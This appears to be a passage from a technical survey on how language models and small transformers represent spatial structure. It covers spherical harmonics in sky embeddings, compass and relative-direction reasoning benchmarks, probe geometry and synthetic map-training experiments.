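The three strongest components of this embedding, those of degree 1, are the globe coordinates x, y and z up to a rotation, so a probe can recover the coordinates from them exactly. On a timeline or a flat map, a probe can only approximate the coordinates by adding up waves. Even a perfectly accurate globe probe can't distinguish the coordinate view from the symmetry view, because both make the same prediction for degree 1. The two views differ at degree 2, where a symmetric embedding has five more components and a model that stores only x, y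 and z has none.

Degree 1's share of the variance depends on how fast the kernel falls. With e⁵ᵗ in place of eᵗ, degree 1 accounts for only 27% of the variance and degree 2 for 29%, although each degree 1 harmonic still accounts for more than any degree 2 harmonic.

### Harmonics in the sky activations

Storan and colleagues looked for the higher degrees in the activations that Berdnikov and Liokumovich released. For each model, they chose the layer where a linear formula recovers positions best, averaged the activations over the 25 sentences and kept the top 16 components. They gave less weight to objects in crowded areas of the sky because the 188 objects are somewhat unevenly spread.

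They first checked whether the similarity of two activations depends only on the angle between the objects. They sorted the pairs into 10° bins and predicted each pair's similarity from the average of its bin. The table shows how much of the variance in similarity these averages explained, and whether the components came in order of degree.

| Model | R², similarity from angle alone | Components in order of degree |
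|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0.58 | yes |
| Mistral Large 2 | 0.49 | yes |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.48 | yes |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.44 | largely |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.40 | largely |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.24 | borderline |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.07 | no |

In Mistral Large 2, the first four components most resemble spherical harmonics of degree 1, the next four resemble degree 2, and the ones after that resemble degree 3. The theorem predicts blocks of three, five and seven. Storan and colleagues attribute the extra component in the first block to the direction that separates stars from constellations. They count five of the seven models as clearly harmonic.

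They then compared the positions of individual objects in Mistral Large 2 with the theory's predictions. Within the first four components, they found the three-dimensional part closest to degree 1 and rotated the predicted positions to fit it. The average cosine between an object's predicted and actual position was 0.92. For degree 2, they searched components five to twelve for the best five-dimensional part, and the cosine was 0.73. This kind of search will always find some agreement, so they repeated it with the objects' positions shuffled, which gave cosines of 0.12 and 0.17.

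The new evidence is the result for degree 2, which rules out an encoding of x, y and z alone. Storan and colleagues write that the encoding therefore consists of spherical harmonics, rather than the sphere that Berdnikov and Liokumovich had reported. The two descriptions are still close, because the activations form a closed surface with one point for each direction in the sky, and a projection onto the right three dimensions shows it as a round sphere. The higher degrees bend this surface into further dimensions, much as the faster waves turn a ring of months into a saddle.

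If the models stored constellations as isolated labels, each equally far from every other, no pattern over the sky would be stronger than any other, and coarse patterns wouldn't come first. But the harmonics don't show where the symmetry comes from, because any encoding in which similarity falls smoothly with angle will have them, including a mesh of anchor points like the one Gurnee and Tegmark suspected. The symmetry is also rough, since even in the best model the angle leaves over 40% of the variance in similarity unexplained.

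### Four star guides out of 24 books

To connect the harmonics to text, Storan and colleagues needed writing in which stars that are close in the sky also occur close together on the page. They collected 24 public-domain astronomy books, about 1.6 million words in all. For each book, they computed the correlation between M for two objects and the cosine of the angle between them, and kept the books where this correlation was significantly positive. Four passed, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.45. Two are by Olcott, including *A Field Book of the Stars* (1907). Together the four have 131,000 tokens and mention 39 objects often enough to count.

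The three leading components of the embeddings from these books matched the true positions with an average cosine of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled positions. For degree 2, the cosine was 0.39, compared with 0.27.

An obvious objection is that the selection nearly guaranteed the result. The cosine of the angle between two objects is the inner product of their positions, x₁x₂ + y₁y₂ + z₁z₂, which is the kernel that contains only degree 1. Choosing books by their correlation with this kernel therefore selects for a strong degree 1, which is what the test then checks for. The shuffled comparison doesn't correct for this, because Storan and colleagues shuffled the positions only after they had chosen the books. They acknowledge that a book must pass the selection to have the harmonics, but point out that passing doesn't ensure them.

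Some signal remains despite this objection. If no book had any relation to the sky, about one in 24 would pass at the 5% level by chance. Four passed, all with p-values of about 0.01 or less. So some astronomy books do mention neighbouring stars together, as a guide that leads the reader from one star to the next would. But 0.55 is probably an overestimate for such books in general. The test of degree 2 is fairer because the selection didn't directly favour degree 2, and its evidence is weak. In that test, 5% of the shuffles reached 0.35, close to the observed 0.39.

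Storan and colleagues attribute the gap between the books and the model to the amount of text. They simulated word counts from the kernel fitted to the four books, treating that kernel as the truth. At the size of the real sample, the average cosine was mostly between 0.27 and 0.56, and it reached the model's 0.92 with between 32 and 64 times as much text. A large language model may well have been trained on that much stargazing prose. But the simulation uses the kernel of the selected books, so it has the same advantage they do.

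It also leaves out all the other text about stars. In 17 million words of Wikipedia, the correlation used to select the books was 0.01, partly because names such as "Peacock" and "Mimosa" usually refer to something else. If a model's training text resembles Wikipedia more than *A Field Book of the Stars*, the model must pick out the passages that reflect the stars' positions. The sentences about neighbours may help it. A cleaner test would choose the books by type, without using the stars' positions, and then measure both degrees.

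### The missing test on Earth

Nobody appears to have run the harmonic test on places on Earth. The spherical fit by Tiblias and colleagues comes closest, but its only targets were x, y and z, which are the harmonics of degree 1.

The test would be harder than it was for the sky, because the places on Gurnee and Tegmark's world list are concentrated in Europe, with hardly any in the Pacific. Weighting can correct for the concentration but not for the lack of points in the ocean. Harmonics of different degrees overlap when sampled only on land, so a component that looks like degree 2 might be partly degree 1.

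Climate could also explain the harmonic 3z² − 1, which is high near both poles and low at the equator. A model could learn this pattern from words about cold and heat without representing the globe. A pattern such as x² − y² would be better evidence. It is low at both 90° east, near Dhaka, and 90° west, near Memphis, and little besides position links the two cities.

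## Left and right, north and south: how models handle directions

Turning a map moves every place on it, but a person who turns on the spot changes only their heading. English has two sets of words for directions. "North", "east", "south" and "west" are fixed to the ground, while "in front", "right", "behind" and "left" depend on which way the person is facing. Converting one set into the other takes only arithmetic with four numbers, so directions make it easier than cities do to check whether a model respects a symmetry exactly.

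### The group of quarter turns

We can number the compass directions clockwise, with north as 0, east as 1, south as 2 and west as 3, and the relative directions the same way, with "in front" as 0, "right" as 1, "behind" as 2 and "left" as 3. A clockwise quarter turn adds 1, with 4 counting as 0. The turns by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° form a group that acts on both sets of words. A clockwise quarter turn takes "north" to "east" and "east" to "south", and it takes "in front" to "right" and "right" to "behind".

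The person's heading links the two sets:

compass direction = heading + relative direction.

Suppose you are facing east, turn left, and want to know which direction is behind you. East is 1 and a left turn adds 3, which gives 4. This wraps around to 0, so you are now facing north. The direction behind you is 2 more, which is south.

If the whole scene turns 90° clockwise, you start out facing south, turn left to face east, and have west behind you. The words "left" and "behind" stay the same because you turned along with your surroundings, but the answer also turns 90° clockwise, from south to west. A model that treats directions symmetrically should therefore give equivariant answers, meaning that they turn with the scene, even when they are wrong. If it wrongly answers "north" to the first question, it should answer "east" to the second. Its accuracy should not change when every compass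 direction in a question turns by 90°.

The prediction doesn't apply to questions about the sunset, since the sun doesn't set in the north. It also doesn't cover whether diagonal directions are as easy as the main four, because quarter turns can take north-east to south-east but never to north. Treating all eight directions alike requires the larger group of eighth turns.

If a model encoded north, east, south and west as (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, −1) and (−1, 0) in some plane of its activations, the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0) would rotate each vector 90 degrees clockwise to the next, so neighbouring directions would be at right angles. Applying the matrix twice reverses every vector, so opposite directions would have opposite vectors.

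### Six relations in a small Llama model

Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for this kind of geometry in the words for relative position. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct sentences such as "The cup is above the table", combining 61 household objects with six relations: above, below, to the left of, to the right of, in front of and behind. They recorded the activation at the last token before the full stop and trained linear probes to recognise the relation from it.

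The probes were almost always right, even for objects left out of their training, which is unsurprising because the sentence states the relation a few words earlier. The geometry of the probes' weight vectors, one for each relation, is more interesting. If the model had three spatial axes, the vector for "below" would be the reverse of the one for "above". For each pair of opposite relations, the table gives the angle at layer 24 between one vector and the reverse of the other, so 0° means the vectors are exact opposites and 90° means their directions are unrelated.

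| Pair | Full activation space | After reduction to three dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| left and right | 15° | 5° |
| above and below | 63° | 12° |
| in front and behind | 84° | 6° |

In the full space, only the vectors for "left" and "right" are nearly opposite. The vectors for "in front" and "behind" are nearly perpendicular to each other. All three pairs look like neat axes after principal component analysis reduces the vectors to three dimensions.

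The reduction can produce this neatness almost by itself. Take four vectors of length one for above, below, left and right. Let the cosine be −c within each pair, where c is a small positive number, and 0 between the pairs. After centring, the vectors vary in only three directions:

- above minus below, with strength 1 + c
- left minus right, with strength 1 + c
- above plus below, minus left, minus right, with strength 1 − c.

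Reducing to two dimensions keeps the first two directions and discards the third. On this plane, above and below are exact opposites, and left and right are exactly perpendicular to them. This happens whether c is 0.9 or 0.01. The same argument applies to three pairs in three dimensions.

The results for a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, fit this explanation. At layer 20, above and below are 78° from being opposites in the full space, and left and right are 80° away. After reduction to two dimensions, those gaps shrink to 0.6° and 11°. The reduction can only amplify opposition that already exists, but a slight opposition may come from fitting the probes, because a probe that separates one relation from the others tends to point away from all of them.

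### Adding "above" to "right"

Tehenan and colleagues also tested whether directions add up. They compared the sum of the vectors for "above" and "right" with the vector for "diagonally above and to the right", and did the same for the other diagonals. The average angle between the sum and the actual vector was 67° in the full space and 6° on the plane of the first two principal components. When they included "in front" and "behind" and kept three dimensions, the angles ranged from 4° to 34° and averaged about 20°.

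The reduction is less of a problem here because the researchers say they used the subspace they had already found from the six basic relations, so they did not choose the plane to make the diagonals fit. A diagonal placed at random in the right quarter of the plane would be off by about 22° on average, so 6° is a good match. The poor match in the full space could reflect differences in wording unrelated to position.

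But a model could produce sums like this without representing space. A sentence about a diagonal contains both "above" and "right". If each word adds its own vector to the activation, the result is roughly the sum, as it would be for "heavy and red". Comparing directions with pairs of non-spatial words would show how much of the match is specific to directions.

The objects' activations fit the same layout. The average activation of the first object in "above" sentences had a cosine of 0.97 with the probe direction for "above", and the second object's activations roughly mirrored the first's. When the researchers clustered the activations, the clusters matched the stated relation 77.5% of the time. A model that only marked each object with the relation word or its opposite would produce much the same results.

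The study deals with static positions and leaves out rotation. A test of rotation could fit a matrix that maps above to right, right to below, below to left and left to above, then check whether it also maps "above and to the right" to "below and to the right". The check is needed because a matrix that fits the first four relations always exists if their vectors are linearly independent, so finding one is not evidence of symmetry.

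### Steering an object to the left

Tehenan and colleagues tested whether the model uses these directions by adding them to its activations. They asked the model where the object was and added one direction from the reduced space, such as the one for "left", at the final token before the answer. They counted a trial as a success if the answer contained the intended word, and ran 100 trials for each relation.

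| Intended answer | Successes out of 100 |
|---|---|
| above | 100 |
| below | 100 |
| left | 100 |
| right | 79 |
| in front | 62 |
| behind | 5 |

These results show that the added vectors affect the output, but not that the model moved the object in an internal scene. A vector that only made the word "left" more likely would score just as well. Adding the vector at the last token, immediately before the answer, makes this simpler explanation more plausible.

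A follow-up question could test whether steering changes the position the model represents or only promotes a word. Suppose the text places a cup above a book, and steering makes the model answer that the cup is to the left of the book. If the model is then asked where the book is relative to the cup, it should answer "right" if the represented position has changed, and "left" or "below" if steering only promotes a word.

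The failures are also hard to reconcile with three axes. On a true axis, pushing an activation one way should work about as well as pushing it the other, but "in front" succeeded 62 times and "behind" only five. "Behind" did far worse despite being a single word, which doesn't fit the researchers' suggestion that "in front of" is harder to steer because it spans several tokens. The vectors for "in front" and "behind" were also nearly perpendicular in the full space, unlike those of the other pairs, so the reduction may have given them an axis that the model doesn't use.

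### Do the compass words lie on a circle?

Days and months form circles in the leading components of some models, according to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, though *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) disputes that weekdays do. No one appears to have published a similar study of north, east, south and west in a language model's activations.

The wave account doesn't clearly predict a prominent circle. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that words such as "east" and "west" commonly occur together, as do "left" and "right". Opposites may therefore be more strongly associated than neighbouring directions, which would weaken the circle. But compounds such as "north-east" bring neighbouring directions together, so one would have to count how often each pairing occurs to know which association is stronger.

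The words "north", "south", "east" and "west" would also make a poor test of whether a model arranges directions in a circle. As with "above", "below", "left" and "right", a slight opposition within each pair is enough for a principal component analysis to produce a square, whose corners always lie on a circle. A test with all eight compass directions could fail, because north-east would have to fall between north and east, and the eight points would have to be evenly spaced. Even if the test succeeded, the position of "north-east" could come from adding the vectors for "north" and "east". Finnish and Estonian have separate words for the diagonals, so a circle in those languages would be better evidence.

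### Walking south along the east shore

Behaviour is easier to test than activations, and researchers have done much more of it. Cohn and Blackwell (2024), in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions*, built 5,760 questions from six templates. In the first, someone walks south along a lake's east shore, and the model has to say which way the lake lies (west). The others vary the scene:

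- In two templates, the walker turns round and heads back, which doesn't change the answer.
- One asks about a bandstand in the middle of a park, and another about a road the walker is following.
- Two ask for the direction of the sea from the shore of an island, where the answer is the reverse of the lake's.

Each template appears with eight headings, two shores or sides for each heading, six grammatical persons ("I am", "she is") and ten means of travel, from walking to unicycling. Random guessing among eight directions would score 12.5%.

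The best of the eight models tested in 2024, a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored 59.5%. All eight models correctly answered only 294 of the questions. More than half of the 628 questions that no model answered correctly were about the road. The models did much better on a separate set of 100 simpler questions, such as which way you face when watching the sun set, and all scored above 80%.

A year later, Cohn and Blackwell (2025), in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions, Revisited*, reported results for 28 models. OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, scored highest at 92%. GPT-4.5 scored 83% and OLMo 2 scored 16%. Mistral Small, the best model they could run on a laptop, scored 41%.

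These scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the questions happen to form a complete test of symmetry. Each combination of template, person and means of travel has 16 questions, one for each heading and side. Quarter turns sort these into four sets of four. A model that is symmetric under quarter turns and always answers a given question the same way would get all four questions in a set right or all four wrong. Adding eighth turns and mirror reflections gives a group of 16 transformations that can turn any question into any other, so if the model were symmetric under all of them, it would get all 16 right or all 16 wrong.

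The researchers didn't report results for these sets, but their other figures show that the older models broke the symmetry. A half turn exchanges north and south, so a symmetric model should answer "north" instead of "south" exactly as often as the reverse. The best model of 2024 answered "north" instead of "south" 138 times and "south" instead of "north" ten times. A version of GPT-4 Turbo answered "east" instead of "west" 212 times and never the reverse. Some other models leaned towards south or west instead, and Cohn and Blackwell had no good explanation.

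Accuracy for each correct answer shows the same thing. Each of the eight directions is the answer to 720 questions, and a model that treated all eight alike would do equally well on each. In the 2025 results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 83% of the time when the answer was south-east but only 61% when it was north, a gap too large to be due to chance with that many questions. Most models did better on the four main directions than on the diagonals, which is consistent with quarter-turn symmetry because a quarter turn never takes a main direction to a diagonal. Among the main directions, though, o1 used the fewest reasoning tokens for north and the most for east, which breaks the symmetry because a quarter turn takes north to east.

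Accuracy also varied with irrelevant details. GPT-3.5 Turbo did best on walking and hiking and worst on unicycling, racing and driving, and it was less accurate with prompts using "she is" than with those using "he is". Cohn and Blackwell observe that if a model were truly reasoning, its accuracy would not depend on the traveller's gender or means of travel.

GPT-4.5 made a different kind of mistake. It missed only the questions from the road template, but it got all of those wrong, mostly by giving a direction along the road instead of the direction to it. It failed the same way for every heading, so the error is fully consistent with symmetry. The wording partly explains the failure, since "In which direction is the road?" could mean the way the road runs. The researchers also suspect that OpenAI had trained the model on their benchmark.

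### Reasoning models in 2026

The best models now solve standard compass problems without errors. *QSTRBench* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2026) uses the cardinal direction calculus, a formal system with nine possible relations between two points: the eight compass directions and "same place". "North" means due north, while "north-east" covers every direction between due north and due east. The hardest questions ask a model to combine two relations. If x is north-east of y, and y is south-east of z, then x could be north-east, due east or south-east of z, and a correct answer has to name all three.

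GPT-5.2, Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 99 questions correctly. With its reasoning effort set to high, GPT-5.2 did so in each of three runs. Of the 33 configurations tested, 30 reversed the relation correctly in every case, inferring that if x is north of y, then y is south of x. Weaker models still failed on simple combinations; GPT-4o and three others answered incorrectly when asked what follows if x is north of y and y is north of z.

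The 81 combinations include every quarter turn of every problem, so a model with a perfect score gives answers that respect this symmetry. It need not rotate anything internally to do so, since it could also work through the problem in words or recall the published table. Effort still differed between directions. Kimi K2, for example, wrote more when the answer was a diagonal than when it was one of the four main directions. Cohn and Blackwell suggest that a diagonal problem amounts to two problems, one for north–south and one for east–west. In this calculus the diagonals are also broader categories than the main directions, so an eighth turn isn't a symmetry of the problem.

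There appear to be no results for the latest frontier models on the older set of 5,760 questions. The newest study to use that set, from November 2026, compares its own small models' scores with the 2025 scores.

### When the viewer turns

Compass questions become harder when the model has to track a changing heading. Sidhu and Hockenmaier (2026), in *Grid Spatial Understanding*, tested this on grids described in text. In one setting, "right" and "forward" always follow the axes of the grid, so "right 2, forward 1" leads from (0, 0) to (2, 1). In the other, directions depend on which way the traveller is facing. "Right 2" then means turning to face along the x-axis and moving two steps, and "forward 1" continues in that direction to (3, 0).

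The table shows how often models correctly described a path in words in each setting and how often they could translate compass directions into relative ones.

| Model | Fixed directions | Directions that turn with the traveller | Compass to relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69% | 6% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 47% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 67% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 100% |

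In their written reasoning, the older large models often worked out the new heading correctly after a turn, but ignored it in the next step and continued as though the directions were fixed. A small model, FlanT5-large, reached 95% in the turning setting after training on 3,000 examples, so the task doesn't require a very large network.

Even Gemini scored only 93 out of 100 at describing where one object was relative to another from a viewer's position. The models' most common mistake was to swap front and back. When an object stood between the viewer and a second object, many models placed it "behind" the second object. That would be correct if the second object were also a viewer facing the same way, so part of the difficulty is deciding whose front is meant.

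*How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) removes the compass words. Its questions describe someone who turns on the spot and sees an object each time. For example, you see a lamp, turn right by 90° and see a clock, turn left by 180° and see a vase, then turn left by 270°. The question is what you see now. In quarter turns to the right, the turns add up to 1 − 2 − 3 = −4, a full circle, so the answer is the lamp. If you end up facing a new direction, the correct answer is "unknown".

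This task involves little more than the group of quarter turns. People got every question right. The models' average accuracy on questions with two to five turns was as follows:

| Model | Immediate answer | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 53% | 58% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 70% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76% | 86% |

Models also trained on images, such as Qwen3-VL and Gemini, generally did better than comparable text-only models, although none of the questions included a picture. The reasoning budget was only 1,024 tokens, which may have limited some models' performance. Qwen3-32B did worse with reasoning than without it on questions with four or five turns.

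Yang and colleagues then trained linear probes on the activations at the end of each turn. In most layers, the probes identified the direction and angle of the latest turn more than 99% of the time. They were much less accurate at identifying the heading relative to the start. The text states the direction and angle of each turn, but the model has to compute the heading by adding up all the turns so far. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the heading became easier to read up to about layer 20 of 28 and then harder again, as the model moved on to choosing an object. The researchers conclude that the models have trouble connecting a heading with the object seen in that direction. The probes were classifiers with a separate label for each heading, so they don't show whether the four headings are arranged in a circle.

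Turning around changes relative directions, such as in front and behind, but not compass directions, and some models confuse the two. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, asked 142 people and 46 models questions such as "Chicago is North of Ali. Ali turns around. Chicago is ___ Ali." The answer is still north, whether the landmark is a distant city or a nearby painting, but people were right 64% of the time with distant landmarks and 58% with nearby objects. Gemma-4-12B, the model whose errors most resembled people's, showed the same pattern and on average preferred the wrong answer in both cases. When "in front of" replaced "north of", both people and Gemma again did better with distant landmarks.

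The stronger models made fewer of these mistakes. Over the whole test, which also covered everyday events such as soup heating on a stove, DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 87%, compared with 71% for people. Studdiford and Lupyan disturbed individual neurons and found that the resemblance to people depended mostly on neurons that respond to a scene's particular content rather than its abstract structure. For example, a painting suggests a room, where people seldom use compass directions, and a purely geometric calculation would ignore that.

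### Turning the whole scene

No published study appears to have tested current models by rotating each scene step by step and comparing the answers question by question, though two older experiments come close.

In 2022, Patel and Pavlick drew small grid worlds out of text characters, where a special character's position stood for a direction. They showed GPT-3 examples of some directions, such as north, east and north-east, and tested it on others, such as south, west and south-west (*Evaluating Spatial Understanding of Large Language Models*, 2023). According to *The Vector Grounding Problem*, GPT-3 could extend the pattern to the missing directions, even in rotated worlds, while smaller models could not. GPT-3 must already have had some information about how the direction words relate to one another, because the examples alone didn't supply it.

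Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, turned the coordinate system instead of the scene. They used compass directions to describe where three objects were in a room, then asked for the objects' coordinates. East is normally (1, 0), but in some prompts they stated that the axes had turned. The table shows how often each model placed all three objects correctly when told to think step by step.

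| Model | Usual axes | Turned 90° | Turned 180° | Turned 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98% | 24% | 9% | 13% |
| GPT-3.5 | 82% | 27% | 29% | 22% |
| Claude | 85% | 30% | 49% | 11% |
| PaLM-2 | 84% | 38% | 91% | 38% |

GPT-4 correctly stated the new coordinates of each direction every time, so its errors came from applying them inconsistently rather than from misinterpreting the instruction. PaLM-2 did well on the half turn, perhaps because a half turn only changes signs, while a quarter turn also swaps the two coordinates. But GPT-4 did worst on the half turn, so that can't be the whole explanation.

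Redefining the axes is a different test from turning the scene, because it overrides a convention that appears countless times in a model's training text, whereas moving the objects from the east wall to the south wall leaves the meaning of "east" unchanged. A model could treat all four walls alike and still fail when the axes are redefined. The models Wu and colleagues tested are also several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of how models in 2026 would perform.

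Another approach is to train a model on some directions. If it learns a rule that respects the symmetry, the rule should also work for directions left out of the training. In *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?*, Andreakis, Blackwell and colleagues (2026) tried this with Gemma-3-1B and the 5,760 compass questions. Before training, the model scored 4.4%, well below chance, because it usually repeated a direction from the question. After training on about 78% of the questions, it scored 100%.

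When the researchers left all questions with one particular answer, such as north, out of training, the model got 93.9% of those questions right. All 44 mistakes were about the park. The model had therefore largely extended the rule to an answer it had never given in training, although the word still appeared in the questions.

The model did much worse when the researchers left out every question containing "north-east" or "south-west". Accuracy on the missing questions was 33%, and zero for the island. Andreakis and colleagues take this as evidence that the model only matches patterns in sentences. But the heading and the shore in these questions are always at right angles, so every diagonal question names either north-east or south-west, and leaving those two out removes all the diagonals. The model had to generalize from the four main directions to the four diagonals, and no quarter turn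 changes a main direction into a diagonal. The result is evidence against symmetry under eighth turns, while the result for a single missing answer is fairly good evidence for symmetry under quarter turns.

Symmetry doesn't guarantee understanding, either. After training on the first lake template alone, the model got every island question wrong because it named the direction opposite the shore, which is correct for a lake. This rule is perfectly equivariant, so its accuracy doesn't depend on the heading in either setting.

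Near-perfect accuracy doesn't guarantee symmetry either. Andreakis and colleagues later trained the model on new sentences with other vocabulary, and one version answered all but five of the 5,760 questions correctly. All five errors involved someone unicycling south-east along the south-west side of a road, where the model answered "north-west" instead of "north-east". It answered correctly for the same unicyclist and kind of road in the other 15 combinations of heading and side.

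## Small models trained on maps whose geometry is known

Researchers who train small models from scratch on artificial data know the true space exactly and choose what information about it the data contain. They can move cities or include only statements about distance, which nobody can do with a language model's training text.

### Seven tasks, 5,075 cities

In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Core Francisco Park took the coordinates of 5,075 real cities and gave each city a random number as its name. He then generated a million questions with answers for each of seven geometric tasks. A typical line is dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769, which gives the distance between two cities in tenths of a degree on a flat map of longitude and latitude. He trained transformers with six layers and 128 numbers per activation on these lines, character by character, without giving them any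 coordinates.

Each question uses randomly chosen cities, so neighbours don't appear together more often than distant cities do. This removes the co-occurrence pattern from which the text-statistics account derives its maps, so a model can learn about the map only from the answers.

The definition of a task determines which changes to the map would leave every answer the same, and therefore how much about the map can be inferred from the answers.

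| Task | What the model has to give | Changes of the map that alter no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | distance between two cities | shifts, turns, reflections |
| Perimeter | length of the outline of a polygon of cities | shifts, turns, reflections |
| Angle | angle formed by three cities, 0° to 180° | shifts, turns, reflections, uniform scaling |
| Triangle area | area between three cities | every affine map that preserves area |
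| Inside | whether a city lies within the convex hull of others | every invertible affine map |
| Crossing | whether two line segments intersect | every invertible affine map |
| Compass | one of eight directions from one city to another | shifts, uniform scaling |

The convex hull is the outline a rubber band would form if stretched around the cities. Triangle area stays the same even under some changes that distort distances, such as doubling the map's width and halving its height. Rotating the map affects only one of the seven tasks, compass.

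### Why a probe finds north in a model that has none

If Park had rotated his map by 90° before generating the distance data, every distance would have stayed the same and the training file would have been identical. A network trained on it from the same random weights would also have ended up identical. Nothing in a model trained only on distances can therefore depend on the map's orientation.

A linear probe can still read longitude and latitude from such a model. If the probe z = Wh + b recovers the position z from the activation h, then

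Rz = (RW)h + Rb

recovers the position on a map turned by R, with exactly the same accuracy. The researcher supplies the orientation by choosing the coordinates that the probe has to match. The same holds for mirror images and for the stretched map that triangle area allows, since every change in the table is affine and a linear formula with a constant can undo it.

The R² of Park's probes came close to 1 for six of the seven tasks. The exception was crossing, which the model failed to learn on its own.

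### Threads, sheets and fragments

The encodings behind these similar scores look very different. Park plotted the leading principal components of the cities' activations at layer 5:

- Distance gave thread-like shapes.
- Angle gave a two-dimensional sheet, and so, often, did perimeter.
- Triangle area tended to give arcs.
- Compass gave separate fragments, one for each of many local groups of cities.
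- Inside gave a diffuse cloud.

The patterns were fairly consistent across random starts and formed early. In the angle model, nearby cities first clustered together while the loss stayed flat, and then the clusters spread out into a map. The shape was essentially fixed after the first 15% of training, although accuracy kept improving long after that.

It would be neat if each task's symmetries explained its shape, but distance and perimeter rule this out. They have the same symmetries, and they even contain the same information, provided the polygons include triangles. For any four cities A, B, C and D, write AB for the distance between A and B, and per for the perimeter of a triangle. Then

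per(ABC) + per(ABD) − per(ACD) − per(BCD) = 2(AB − CD).

A fifth city E gives AB − CE and AB − DE in the same way. Adding the three differences to per(CDE) gives three times AB. The full set of perimeters therefore determines all the distances, yet one task produces threads and the other usually produces a sheet. The difference must come from how the network computes the answer or how training finds a solution, but Park doesn't explain it.

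He compared models using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which computes a table of inner products between all cities' centred activations for each model, then takes the cosine between the two tables. CKA is 1 if one model's activations are a rotated, mirrored or uniformly scaled copy of the other's. If two models had the same flat map, with equal variance in both directions, and one map was then stretched to twice its width, CKA would be 5/√34 ≈ 0.86.

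CKA between models trained on different single tasks fell as low as 0.48, even with the crossing task excluded, and models trained on distance differed most from the rest. CKA between models trained on two tasks each was always above 0.84, even when the models had no task in common. Adding a third task made little difference in the later layers, where the average levelled off at about 0.85.

One possible reason is that a second task leaves fewer ways to change the map without changing the answers. Triangle area and compass together, for instance, allow only shifts. But this can't be the main reason for distance, perimeter and angle. Turning, mirroring or scaling an undistorted map doesn't change its CKA with another map, so the freedom these tasks leave couldn't have lowered the scores. Park favours a more general explanation, the "multitask scaling hypothesis", that fewer encodings work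 well for many tasks than for one.

A model trained on all seven tasks learned them all, including crossing. Its leading principal components showed a recognisable map of the world, nearly as good as the probe's, although they weren't fitted to coordinates. Park leaves open why the map becomes so prominent. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel offer a possible reason in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*. They prove, for a family of classification tasks from neuroscience, that a system which solves many of them optimally must encode the underlying quantities along roughly perpendicular directions. Four of Park's seven tasks require numerical answers instead of classes, so the proof doesn't directly cover his model.

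### Adding Atlantis

Park then invented 100 cities in the middle of the Atlantic and called them Atlantis. He fine-tuned the seven-task model on 100,000 questions from a single task, along with some of the old data. Each question involved at least one new city. If the model used one map for all seven tasks, learning where Atlantis is from one task should help it with the other six.

Fine-tuning on angles helped the model use the new cities in all the tasks, while fine-tuning on distances let it use them only in distance questions. Combining tasks didn't fix this. Park expected a model trained on two tasks to do at least as well on each test as the better of the two models trained on one task alone, but pairs that included distance regularly fell short. He also fitted a probe to 4,000 of the old cities and used it to locate the new ones. The errors were nearly ten times as large when the fine-tuning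 had included distance as when it hadn't.

The distances contain enough information to place a new city, because the model has already placed the old cities, and the distances to three of them that don't lie on one line fix the new city's position. Atlantis's location doesn't explain the failure either, since a model that had Atlantis in its data from the start placed it as well as any other region. Park suspects that training on distances stores new cities in directions of activation space that the other tasks don't use. His evidence is correlational, but the failure persisted in a model twice as wide.

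A single fixed map on activations might carry all 5,075 original cities to their shifted counterparts and still fail for Atlantis, whose activations lie off the sheet. Testing well-known cities therefore doesn't show that equivariance holds for places that a model learned later or in another way.

### Walkers on a grid

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) studies a world simple enough that a formula gives the best possible prediction. A walker starts at the origin of a square grid, takes 20 steps left, right, up or down, and must finish at a given point. The researchers drew walks at random from all the walks that end there. Transformers with one or two layers saw up to eight moves and learned to predict the next one.

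If the walker has to return to the origin, let u = x + y and v = x − y, and let τ be the number of steps left. Every move changes u and v by +1 or −1 each, and its probability is

¼ (1 − uΔu/τ)(1 − vΔv/τ).

A walker at (2, 2) after eight steps has u = 4, v = 0 and τ = 12. It moves left or down with probability 1/3 each, and right or up with probability 1/6 each. These probabilities depend only on the time and the walker's displacement from the endpoint, so they stay the same if the walker and the endpoint are shifted together. In a second version, the walk ends at one of two points, and in a third, four obstacles break the symmetry under shifts.

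In all three versions, the activation right after the first attention step was close to a linear function of x/t, y/t and log t, where t is the number of steps taken so far. Predicting the activations from these numbers, as in the reversed probe of Kutluozen and colleagues, gave an R² of 0.86 to 0.99. For a given t, this is the coordinate code, in which one step east adds the same vector wherever the walker stands.

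The model builds this code with an attention head that averages over all past moves with nearly equal weights. Each move contributes a vector, and the vectors for left and right are opposite, as are those for up and down. After right, right, up and left, the average is a quarter of one step right plus a quarter of one step up, which is the walker's position divided by the number of moves, t.

Later layers distort this flat grid to reflect the probabilities of the next move. The encodings of the different versions are very similar after attention, with a CKA of 0.95 to 0.97 between the well-trained models, and then diverge. Between the simplest version and a one-layer model of the obstacle version, CKA fell from 0.82 to 0.43.

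The early layers keep more information than the next prediction requires. The obstacles are at (±1, 0) and (±3, 0), so a walker at (−2, 0), (0, 0) or (2, 0) can only go up or down, with the same probabilities at all three points. A model could represent these points identically, but their representations are still distinct after attention.

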